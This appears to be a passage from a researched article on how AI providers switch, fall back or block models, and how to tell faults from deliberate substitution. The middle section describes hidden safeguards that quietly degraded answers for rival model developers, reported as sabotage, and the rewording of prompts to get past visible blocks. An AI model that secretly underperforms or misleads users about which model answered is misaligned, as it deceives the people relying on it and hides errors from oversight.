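| Developing frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Fallback or block | Block | Block |

When programmers call Anthropic's models directly, a flagged request by default produces a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber", "bio" or "frontier_llm", and no other model answers. The refusal is returned as a successful response, so a program that checks only for error codes will miss it. Customers can ask for automatic fallback to another model, and the response then includes the name of the model that wrote it.

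Once a conversation has fallen back to a substitute model, Anthropic remembers this for about an hour and can send later messages straight to the substitute. Those later responses lack the marker that shows a handover, because no model refused those messages. An auditor who counts only the markers will undercount the substituted answers, and should read the model name in every response and the list of attempts in the billing data. Inspect, a testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, records the model behind each answer. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* also warns that the tool's fallback setting has no effect when Claude is reached through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service, so whether a test produces a substitute answer or a refusal can depend on the route.

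In June 2026, before GPT-6 came out, OpenAI described a procedure for Codex that lets the user decide whether to switch models. When a request looks risky, Codex displays a message about additional safety checks and the user waits. If the check finds no problem, the answer continues. Otherwise, the user sees "This content can't be shown." The user may also see a button to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI says Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", and that the same would apply to ChatGPT once it had the control.

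That promise covers only the retry button. It doesn't cover ChatGPT's routing of emotional conversations, which uses a different mechanism, or the model switches that happen after a user reaches a usage limit.

In OpenAI's API, the service through which programs call its models, suspicious cybersecurity activity leads to an error or a loss of access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the company may temporarily cut off a whole organisation, even over one reckless customer, if it doesn't send a separate identifier for each user. With these identifiers, OpenAI can restrict only that customer, after warnings and a human review. A block can be hard on a business, but the error makes clear that the chosen model didn't answer.

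The two companies' defaults suit different people. A student who wants a quick answer will probably prefer Anthropic's automatic switch. Someone measuring a model, or paying for a particular one, is better off with a pause or an error. Anthropic's users can get a pause by turning automatic switching off. If they leave it on, they may have to stop the replacement model, change the menu back and try again, as one user complained in a comment under Anthropic's announcement of visible switching.

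### Triggers outside the message

Like the pharmacist with the lecture notes, a user can trigger a switch to another model without typing anything risky. Anthropic's classifiers also examine material from connected services, such as a company's document store.

The cause can be harder to find in software built on these models. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's private reasoning, and the instruction that triggers the block is often one a developer wrote months earlier, such as a request for a "reasoning" field in every answer. A customer using that software would see an ordinary question fail and have no reason to suspect the hidden instruction. For these blocks, Anthropic recommends no fallback model and tells developers to change the instruction.

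If an OpenAI account has recently sent many requests that the company's systems flag as risky, OpenAI may run additional checks on every request from that account to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including harmless ones. OpenAI planned to share this status between Codex and ChatGPT, so a security engineer's work in one could slow down private conversations in the other. The checks end after a period without further flags, but OpenAI does not specify how long.

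Anthropic says it considers "account trust signals" as it refines its safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5, but it doesn't list them. Anthropic and OpenAI both relax some restrictions for customers they have vetted. In OpenAI's API, the model behind a short name can depend on the access OpenAI has approved for the account. Two people who send the same prompt may therefore get different models under published rules. Before treating a difference as evidence of secret targeting, they should compare their verification status, their recent flags and everything else the model could read.

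### The argument over silent safety measures

The best argument for switching models silently is that people can learn from a visible block how to get around it. Someone seeking forbidden help can reword a request until the notice stops appearing, so the classifier has to catch the rewordings too, and a broader classifier catches more innocent people. If nothing changes on the screen, the person can't tell which wording worked, and the company can target a much smaller set of requests.

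Anthropic said it had used invisible safeguards because they allowed it to release Fable 5 quickly "with very few false positives", according to a company statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, ClaudeDevs, the company's account for developers, said the visible version would be easier to work around and would wrongly flag more requests while Anthropic improved it.

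The main reply is that an open refusal lets people go elsewhere. A researcher whom Fable 5 turns away can try another company's model the same afternoon, while one who unknowingly receives a poor design for a training system may spend weeks on it and blame the idea. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, by mkotlikov, stresses this difference between a model that declines and one that sabotages its own work. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, told followers that losing access "in an under the table fashion" was appalling. So although a silent safeguard may make fewer mistakes, each mistake can harm the researcher much more.

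Silence also makes mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic asks users to report wrongful switches by clicking a button on the fallback or filing an appeal, and it uses the reports to adjust its classifiers, but users can't report a weakening they haven't noticed. The claim of very few false positives may well be true, but only Anthropic could check it, and it would have done so without the complaints that normally expose errors.

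The hidden safeguard also probably would not have fooled its intended targets. A rival laboratory developing a large model constantly measures its training code and can give the same problem to several AI systems. If the weakening was severe enough to slow such a laboratory down, its engineers had a fair chance of noticing, while a student with one subscription had almost no chance.

Anthropic's choice of topic weakens its case further. The argument from probing is strongest where a single success could be catastrophic, as with biological weapons, yet Anthropic made its biology safeguard visible from the start and hid the one that restrained people who might be building competing models. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up developers who might lack adequate safeguards, which is a serious concern, but the measure also protected its business. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research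 group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Customers could not tell whether Anthropic had set the boundary for safety or for business reasons.

A company can discourage probing without hiding the block. Anthropic now charges for many blocked requests about biology, frontier model development and the extraction of reasoning, even when the customer gets no output. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Trying thousands of wordings to get past a block therefore costs money. By September 2026 Anthropic reported that false positives were lowest in these categories. This suggests that a visible safeguard on model development can become fairly precise within a few months, though the figure may partly reflect how few people ask about the subject. Charging is unfair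 to innocent users who are blocked, since they pay for the refusal.

The ChatGPT case has a different reason for discretion. A banner saying that software has detected distress could humiliate someone who is grieving or annoy someone who was only being friendly. But OpenAI could have left out the diagnosis and still shown the model's name beside each answer, as Anthropic does.

The case against silence seems stronger to me for a product that people pay for and rely on, because the errors of a hidden measure harm the people least able to discover them.

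### Reading a provider's documents

These points help in working out what a provider's documents allow it to do:

1. Check the date and save a copy. The current Fable 5 system card no longer contains the paragraph that caused the dispute.
2. Find the page for the exact route in use, whether that is an app, a coding tool, a direct connection or another company's cloud. Rules for one often don't hold for the next.
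3. Look closely at the verbs. "Fall back" and "reroute" mean that another model answers, and "block" means that none does. "Limit effectiveness" can mean a worse answer from the right model, which no label will reveal.
4. Treat a trigger introduced by "like" or "such as" as an example. The real list may be much longer.
5. Look for the exact name of the replacement. Nobody can check a log against "a less capable model".
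6. Establish how far the switch reaches: one message, the rest of a conversation, a whole account or an entire organisation. Then look for how long it lasts and how to appeal.
7. Find out where the notice appears. It may be on the screen, in a log or available only to users who ask, and a company that "plans to add" notices hasn't added them yet.
8. See whether the user can refuse the switch, and whether verification changes the rules.
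9. Ask what any percentage is a percentage of. A small share of all traffic can be most of one laboratory's work.
10. Read promises narrowly. A commitment about one button, topic or model doesn't extend to the others.

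## Telling a fault from a deliberate switch

A provider's documents cover only planned switches. In August 2025 Anthropic accidentally began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, and it took a month to start installing a fix. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that by late August users were speculating that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed its models.

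### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic was preparing to let Sonnet 4 read up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once and had configured some servers for this. On 5 August, shorter requests began reaching those servers by mistake. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's technical report, the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted.

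Misrouting was much less common for customers who used Sonnet 4 through other companies' clouds. Anthropic reported that it began on Amazon Bedrock on 12 August and peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google's Vertex AI, it affected less than 0.0004% of requests between 27 August and 16 September.

This was misrouting, but it may not have been substitution. Anthropic described differently configured servers and mentioned no other model, so the label "Sonnet 4" could have been accurate on every bad answer. It didn't explain why short requests did worse on those servers. Some techniques for handling very long inputs adjust every input the same way, which can hurt short ones, but Anthropic hasn't said whether it used one.

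Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September but did not finish deploying the correction to its own service and Vertex AI until 16 September, and to Bedrock until 18 September. *Model output quality* (2025), an incident page on Anthropic's status site, listed the problem as resolved on 9 September. A customer who got a poor answer on 10 September might still have been affected by the fault.

Two other faults overlapped with this one. From 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. At about the same time, new code for choosing the next word exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most likely word. Anthropic confirmed this bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, though its engineers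 could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4. The same prompt could work once and then fail, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

A poor Sonnet 4 answer in the last week of August could have had any of three causes. A stray Thai greeting pointed to one of them, but slightly worse code could have come from any of the three.

Anthropic's first explanation covered only part of the problem. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes a company statement on 30 August that blamed an update to the software running its models. The update had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, and Anthropic had already reversed it. The routing fault peaked on 31 August, after readers could reasonably have concluded that the problem was fixed.

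### Why Anthropic was slow to notice

Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and tried them on a small group first. The tests missed the decline partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). A coding assistant that writes a bad line, sees an error and corrects it can still pass a benchmark, but it is slower and more irritating to use.

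Anthropic also wasn't running quality tests continuously on its live system. A test sent straight to a correctly configured server can't reveal that the load balancer is sending customers' requests elsewhere. The company promised to run continuous tests on live systems and to add more sensitive tests. InfoQ reported that Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. For the routing fault, such a test might have checked that a short request reached a short-context server.

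Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. They limited engineers' access to customers' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers. Early complaints also looked like the usual variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine.

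Misrouting is much easier to catch when requests fail outright. On 24 June 2025, a bad networking rule sent many requests for OpenAI's models to the wrong service, according to OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025). Most of those requests failed, and OpenAI removed the rule after 13 minutes. Anthropic's misrouted requests returned fluent answers, and the fault lasted 30 days before it was fixed.

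Anthropic said it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". It supported this claim for the compiler bug by publishing code that reproduces the bug and giving it to the engineers who had written the faulty algorithm. The Thai greetings that appeared in English answers also suggest a fault, since they wouldn't cut costs. There is less evidence that the routing fault was accidental, because outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's load balancer. An accident is still the more plausible explanation, since sending short requests to servers built for very long ones has no obvious financial benefit.

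### Why honest users disagreed

Anthropic's routing was sticky, which changes who notices a fault. If 0.8% of requests go wrong independently, a user who sends 50 has about a one-in-three chance of meeting at least one:

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{50} \approx 0.33$$

Suppose the system picks a server once and keeps it for the whole conversation. The table shows what 1,000 hypothetical users, each sending 50 requests, would experience on average. In every row, 400 of the 50,000 requests go to the wrong server.

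| How the system picks a server | Users affected | Bad requests per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| Afresh for each request | 331 | 1.2 |
| Once per conversation, with five conversations of 10 requests | 39 | 10.2 |
| Once per conversation, with one conversation of 50 requests | 8 | 50 |

The real system was less rigid than the last two rows, because follow-ups were likely, but not certain, to return to the same server. But the company's overall figure would be 0.8% in all three cases, even though users' experiences would be very different. In the last row, eight people find the product ruined and the other 992 see nothing wrong. If one of the eight posts a failed prompt online, almost everyone who tries it gets a good answer and may conclude that the problem is imaginary.

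Stickiness can also make an accidental fault seem aimed at particular users. The same few people have the problem in message after message, so they may look for something that sets them apart, such as heavy use or a recent argument with customer support.

The 30% figure for Claude Code doesn't reflect these differences. It counts someone with one misrouted message among hundreds the same as someone who lost a day's work, and Anthropic didn't publish how the bad messages were distributed. The figure is consistent with the much smaller share of requests affected. At a rate of 0.8%, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one bad server assignment after about 44 separate assignments, and after fewer once 29 August had passed.

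Fifty messages in one conversation may be little more than one test of the routing. Opening new conversations helps, but if 0.8% of them reach a wrong server, a tester would need about 373, each with a fresh server assignment, for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once.

### Rerouting during an outage

Outages produce a different kind of switch, a planned response to an accidental fault. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, offers models from several companies and depends on outside suppliers to run them. On 20 July 2026, a supplier began returning errors for GPT-5.3-Codex. GitHub's *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (2026) shows that the company opened an incident at 16:03 UTC. At 16:39, GitHub announced that it was automatically rerouting traffic and advised users to choose another model. Some requests were still failing at 17:21, and GitHub closed the incident at 18:37.

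GitHub didn't say whether the traffic went to another endpoint for GPT-5.3-Codex or to a different model, which would have been a substitution.

GitHub's other incident reports make it somewhat more likely that requests were rerouted to the same model. In September 2025, after 80% of requests for Claude Opus 4.1 had failed, GitHub announced plans in *Claude Opus 4 is experiencing degraded performance* (2025) to add infrastructure providers that could take over. After a Claude Fable 5 outage on 29 July 2026, GitHub promised "endpoint redundancy" in *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026). Both plans seem to mean reaching the same model by another route. The advice on 20 July also fits, since users would have had less need to change models by hand if GitHub had already changed them. But in February 2026, GitHub mentioned work on "automatic model failover" in *Incident with Copilot*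 (2026), which could mean rerouting to the same model or to a different one.

GitHub disclosed the rerouting on its status page while it was happening, though only to people who looked there. According to GitHub, Copilot Chat users can also see which model produced each response by hovering over it. That model name would have been the first thing to check on 20 July.

GitHub promised a detailed analysis of the cause. Its July availability report (GitHub, 2026) covers eight incidents but not this one. The omission is weak evidence of concealment, because the report also leaves out two Fable 5 outages from the same month. During one of them, on 16 July, the error rate briefly reached almost 31% (GitHub, *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance*, 2026).

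A missing notice doesn't prove that anyone chose to hide a switch, because a fault can also stop a notice from appearing. On 10 February 2026, about half the people using Claude Opus 4.6 through Copilot in Visual Studio Code, a code editor, ran into failures. GitHub had a message ready to tell them about high usage, but a wrong setting blocked it, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026).

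Sometimes a company attributes model switching to both a fault and a deliberate policy. Users of the AI search service Perplexity accused it of sending them to weaker models to save money. According to the software vendor remio, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed an engineering bug but also said that the company sometimes uses fallback models when demand peaks or the chosen model fails. If so, some switching would continue even with the bug fixed.

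### Working out the cause

Faults tend to correlate with the time, server, hardware or software version, while deliberate switches tend to correlate with the topic, account or plan. Both patterns have exceptions.

A fault can look like a deliberate policy when it affects only some subscription plans. On 7 January 2026, a wrong setting hid Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 from Copilot Pro and Business subscribers but not from those on Pro+ and Enterprise, according to GitHub's *Some models missing in Copilot* (2026). A server problem can have the same effect when different plans use different servers. The following month, ChatGPT's paid plans had errors for about 105 minutes because one group of GPT-5.2 servers ran short of capacity (OpenAI, 2026).

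A decision can also look like a fault. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 Fast disappeared for some Copilot users, and GitHub opened an incident. GitHub's *Claude Opus 4.6 Fast not appearing for some Copilot users* (2026) explains that administrators at those users' own organisations had changed the settings. In April, Anthropic's pricing page stopped listing Claude Code as part of the 20-dollar Pro plan for some people. Anthropic's head of growth said publicly that this was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups (Fortune, 2026), but people comparing screens could easily have taken it for a glitch.

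A link between bad answers and a topic can also be misleading. The Sonnet 4 fault affected short requests, and a similar fault could just as easily affect long ones. Lawyers who paste in whole contracts would then see more bad answers than people asking for recipes, even though no routing rule mentioned law.

Separating these possibilities takes records, preferably started before anything goes wrong. For each request, they should include:

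- the time, with its time zone, and a label for the conversation
- the model requested, the model named in the response and any request identifier
- the account, its plan, its verification status and any recent safety flags
- the route, such as an app or a particular cloud, and the version of any software used
- the full prompt, attached files and settings, together with the complete response or error

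Outsiders rarely see which server or chip handled a request. The request identifier matters because the provider may be able to look this up.

With these records, an investigator can work through the likely causes:

1. Separate the responses that name another model from those that merely seem worse. The first group shows a switch directly, while the second could have many explanations.
2. Plot both groups against time and compare them with status pages, release notes and software updates. A sudden start is ambiguous, because new rules and new bugs both arrive on a particular day.
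3. Repeat an affected prompt in several new conversations. A rule about the topic should usually give the same result each time, while a fault on a few servers should come and go.
4. Send the prompt by another route, such as a different cloud. If only one route gives bad answers, the weights are probably fine, though safety rules can also differ between routes.
5. Alternate a sensitive prompt with a harmless one of similar length, using two accounts at the same times of day. Send the harmless ones alone first, since the sensitive ones may get an account flagged and change everything that follows.
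6. Give the provider the request identifiers and ask whether a rule applied, which servers answered and when the behaviour began.

The fifth step matters because the topic of a request is often correlated with the time it is sent. Suppose a company logs 1,000 requests and counts how often the response names a different model from the one requested. Its security team works mostly in the afternoon, and everyone else works mostly in the morning.

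| Type of question | Switched in the morning | Switched in the afternoon | Switched overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1 of 100 | 60 of 400 | 61 of 500 (12.2%) |
| Other | 4 of 400 | 15 of 100 | 19 of 500 (3.8%) |

Both types of question are switched at the same rate, 1% in the morning and 15% in the afternoon. The overall rate in the last column is three times as high for security questions only because a larger share of them were sent in the afternoon. This points towards a shortage of capacity or a fault. If routing is sticky, the conclusion is less certain, because the 60 switched requests might come from only six conversations.

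Several causes can also operate at once. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company's 2026 investigation of complaints about Claude Code found three separate changes, each affecting "a different slice of traffic on a different schedule". In such a case, an investigator won't find a single start date.

### When the two look the same

Suppose a company wanted to save money by sending 0.8% of conversations, chosen at random, to servers that gave worse answers. With sticky routing and an unchanged label, its customers would see much what Sonnet 4 users saw in August 2025. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why collecting more answers wouldn't help:

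$$\frac{P(\text{deliberate} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{fault} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{deliberate})}{P(\text{fault})} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{deliberate})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{fault})}$$

The first fraction on the right is how likely a deliberate switch seemed, relative to a fault, before anyone examined the data. The second is how many times more probable the data are if the switch was deliberate than if it was a fault. If a company has disguised its switch as a fault, the second fraction is close to 1, so even a million responses would barely change the investigator's initial odds.

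A financial motive doesn't prove that a switch was deliberate. Many accidental faults save money, because software often fails by doing less work than it should. The GPT-5 autoswitcher's failure may well have saved OpenAI money, but OpenAI called it a breakdown and repaired it.

Customers can test a company's explanation if it gives specifics, as Anthropic did by naming dates, models and clouds. If a customer's logs had shown the same decline on Vertex AI, or well after 18 September, the explanation would have been false or incomplete. Matching logs would have supported it only weakly, because a company ending a secret policy could call it a bug and give the same dates.

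A substitution can also be both a fault and a decision. In the Codex case, a deliberate rule probably caught some accounts by mistake. An accidental misroute can become deliberate if engineers discover it and their managers leave it in place because it is cheaper. Nothing changes for the customer at that point, so someone has to ask the provider when it first knew about the misroute.

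## Weighing complaints that the model got worse

Most people who suspect a switch have kept no request logs. Their evidence is a run of poor answers and similar reports from others online. When OpenAI and Anthropic investigated such complaints about their coding tools, they found changed settings and small faults, and neither reported a substituted model. But complaints about GPT-4o and GPT-5.3-Codex did involve real switches, so vagueness alone is no reason to dismiss a complaint.

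### The 2023 argument over GPT-4

In the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had gotten worse, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it. The study compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

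Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but not its ability. In the version of the study they examined, all 500 test numbers were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always answered "composite". Neither model did the divisions, so both were guessing.

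A later version of the study used 500 primes and 500 composites, and the March model still scored far higher, at the 84% given above. This only partly answers the objection, because the researchers drew the composites at random. Roughly 95% of the composites in that range have a factor below 30, which makes many of them easy to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor had left those out.

The coding results had a similar problem. The researchers checked whether the model's output would run unedited, so the June model lost marks for adding text around the code. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the added text would still break a customer's program if it expected bare code. In a later talk, they said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the ability (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023).

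OpenAI offered both snapshots openly under their dates, so the study isn't evidence of secret substitution, but it does show how much can change when a name moves to a new snapshot. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to call either model better or worse in general. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a newer example. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single name that OpenAI can point at updated versions, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

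### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. OpenAI's own usage figures showed no obvious decline, but the company assigned some of its engineers to investigate full time. Tibo and the Codex team published the findings on 31 October in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025).

The engineers began by moving all OpenAI staff to the setup that outside users had, so that their own experience would match their customers'. They also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on or off, often for only some users, and were removing another 80. A better feedback command let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

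The engineers ran tests on each type of hardware and on older versions of the tool. They also trained statistical models to relate hourly user retention to the software version, time of day, server cluster, subscription plan and other factors. If people on certain servers were giving up sooner, the engineers could then investigate those servers.

The team found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline, but it did find several small ones:

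- Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI took it out of service.
- A bug in the code that restricts the model's choice of words could make an answer change language in mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.
- After failing to edit a file, the model sometimes deleted it and wrote it again, which could go wrong if something interrupted it.
- Codex summarises a long conversation when it runs out of room, a step called compaction. Results got worse with each compaction, and a growing share of sessions used it.

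The team ruled out some suspected causes. For example, two extra line breaks had been accidentally added to the requests sent to the model, but the team concluded that they did no harm.

The search was broad enough to make the conclusion fairly convincing, but the report gives almost no test scores, so outsiders can't tell how small a decline the tests would have caught. Retention may not reveal a small decline either, since people may keep using a tool that has become slightly worse. The team also removed so many flags within days that it was hard to find out whether one of them had caused a problem. Someone whose English answer turned into Korean halfway through had a valid complaint, even if the problem was rare.

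### Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported speculation that Anthropic had weakened Claude to control costs or to free computing power for Mythos, which the company denied. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that Anthropic initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem that named three changes.

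| In effect | What Anthropic changed | Its reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Cut the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Long thinking made the screen seem frozen | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | Cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated this at every turn | Faster resumption | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
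| 16 to 20 April | Told the model to keep most final answers under 100 words | Opus 4.7 was wordy | Worse code |

All three problems affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the word limit also affected Opus 4.7. Neither the weights nor the API had changed, so a programmer who called the same model directly would have avoided all three.

The changes differ in how deliberate and how open they were. Anthropic chose to reduce the reasoning effort and explained this in a message inside the product, although most users stayed on the new default. The repeated clearing was a fault. The word limit was deliberate, but Anthropic hadn't expected it to harm the code. A commenter quoted by InfoQ objected to changing the system prompt without telling users.

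The clearing bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Some staff were also using a different build from the public one. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It had tested the word limit for several weeks without seeing a decline, and found a 3% drop on one test only when it ran a broader set during the investigation.

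Some users often return to sessions that have been idle for an hour, though Anthropic described this as a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 such sessions open when he read the postmortem, and he estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in recent ones. A test suite that always starts a new session would miss much of what a user like him does.

None of the three changes was in effect from 11 to 15 April. A complaint from those days needs another explanation, such as an old copy of the software, bad luck or a problem that Anthropic didn't find.

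Measurements from outside the company don't establish how large the decline was. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan also cites tests by the company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, almost the same as the 51% for the older Opus 4.1.

### What Laurenzo's logs added

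The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who posted it on Claude Code's GitHub page. Laurenzo had analysed 6,852 session files containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which Claude reads a file or runs a command. The logs ran from January to early April, according to the blog Rentier Digital, and the median length of the reasoning fell from 2,200 characters in January to 600 in March.

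Claw Times, relaying a report in The Register, gives two more measurements. The average number of times Claude read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. Laurenzo's automatic checks for behaviour such as stopping too early never fired before 8 March, then fired about ten times a day until the end of the month.

The postmortem supports much of this. The lower reasoning effort from 4 March could well explain the shorter thinking and fewer files read, and the checks began to fire four days later. The clearing bug fits the signs of forgetfulness in the last days of the logs. InfoQ judged that the symptoms closely matched Anthropic's three causes, but the word limit can't have contributed, because Anthropic introduced it after Laurenzo published.

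The postmortem doesn't support the claim that the trouble began with updates in February. In *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion of the complaint, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that a February change had hidden Claude's reasoning from the screen but hadn't reduced it. The figures for reasoning length therefore need to be read more carefully than the others, because a change in how much reasoning the software shows can look like a change in how much the model does.

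The motive is also uncertain. Anthropic denied that it cut effort because of a shortage of computing power. But according to the postmortem, medium effort helped users' allowances last longer, and the company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure.

The logs come from one team, whose projects may have become harder over the winter. Laurenzo described the work as very consistent, which makes that less likely. The logs are valuable because they contain dates and counts, which anyone could later compare with Anthropic's account.

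### Complaints when nothing has changed

A model that hasn't changed can still have bad days by chance. Suppose it fails one task in five, and a programmer gives it five tasks a day. It will fail at least three of them on about 6% of days, so about one programmer in four will have such a day in any five-day week.

A model's answers can vary even without deliberate randomness. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, explain that tiny rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing, and can build up until the answer changes. They cite research in which such effects moved reasoning models' accuracy by up to 9%. Even in the 2023 study, Kaplan notes, answers from an unchanged version of one model disagreed with each other 2.8% of the time, and those from the other 7.0% of the time.

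Tasks also get harder. People ask for more as they come to trust a tool, and the same request can become more difficult as a software project grows. OpenAI found that Codex users were connecting more outside tools, and that simpler setups did better in its tests.

Long conversations can also make answers worse, and OpenAI now advises Codex users to start new ones. This is sensible, but it can hide a fault. Anthropic's clearing bug also affected old sessions, so a user who started a new one would have stopped seeing the problem without learning its cause.

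The evidence that people's standards rise is unusually good. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models whose versions stay fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes rating both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair.

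The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Adjusting for the content and difficulty of the questions reduced the trend only slightly, to 1.63 points a month. A company could have changed how it ran a fixed snapshot, but the trend was even steeper for models with published weights. The votes are more than two years old, and voters on a free website may differ from paying customers.

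In 2024, voters who preferred one answer over the other chose the stronger model's answer as often at the end of the period as at the start. This suggests that comparing an old answer with a new one side by side is a more reliable way to check a complaint than relying on memory of how good the product used to be.

The number of complaints also depends on what people are paying attention to. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum. In the week after GPT-5's release, the forum had about 700 posts a day, against a three-year average of 125, and 27% of that week's posts expressed dislike of the new version, anger at losing GPT-4o or distress over missing conversations. Some of those people had been affected by the broken router, and others missed the old model. The counts can't show how many people posted because they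 had read someone else's complaint.

### What a complaint is worth

An invented example helps to put a number on this. Suppose a product has a real fault in 10% of months. Loud complaint follows in 90% of the months with a fault and in 40% of the months without one. Over 100 months, this gives:

| | Loud complaint | No loud complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 9 months | 1 month |
| No fault | 36 months | 54 months |

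There is loud complaint in 45 months, and 9 of them have a fault:

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{complaint}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.20$$

Complaints therefore raise the probability of a fault from 10% to 20%, but there is still probably nothing wrong. A substitution is even less likely, because most faults don't involve another model. If one fault in ten did, and those faults drew as many complaints as other faults, the probability of a substitution would be 2%.

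Now suppose someone produces a reproducible log of a prompt that worked nine times out of ten last month and fails nine times out of ten this month, with the same settings. If such a log turns up in 60% of the complaint months with a fault and 3% of those without, that leaves 5.4 months with a fault and about 1.1 without. The probability of a fault then rises to 83%.

The 3% is easy to underestimate because when thousands of people rerun old prompts and post only the failures, somebody will find a striking one by luck. If misleading logs turned up in 30% of the fault-free months, the probability would be only 33%. A log is stronger evidence if its owner chose the prompt before the complaints began.

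Counting complaints from several forums as independent evidence is a worse mistake, because people on those forums read each other's posts and often share the same screenshots. Ten forums may provide little more evidence than one, but treating them as independent in the same formula would give a probability above 99%.

### Why small daily trackers miss small drops

Public trackers score a model's performance instead of relying on users' impressions. One tracker of Claude Code runs 50 programming tasks a day and combines the results into weekly and monthly figures. This is far better than counting complaints, but 50 tasks can reveal only a large decline.

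Suppose a model's success rate falls from 60% to 57%. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the number of tasks needed in each period is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\left[\,0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.57 \times 0.43\,\right]}{(0.60 - 0.57)^2} \approx 4{,}200$$

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. The table shows how a tracker with 50 independent tasks a day would perform when comparing two periods of equal length.

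| Length of each period | Tasks in each period | Chance of detecting the drop |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 6% |
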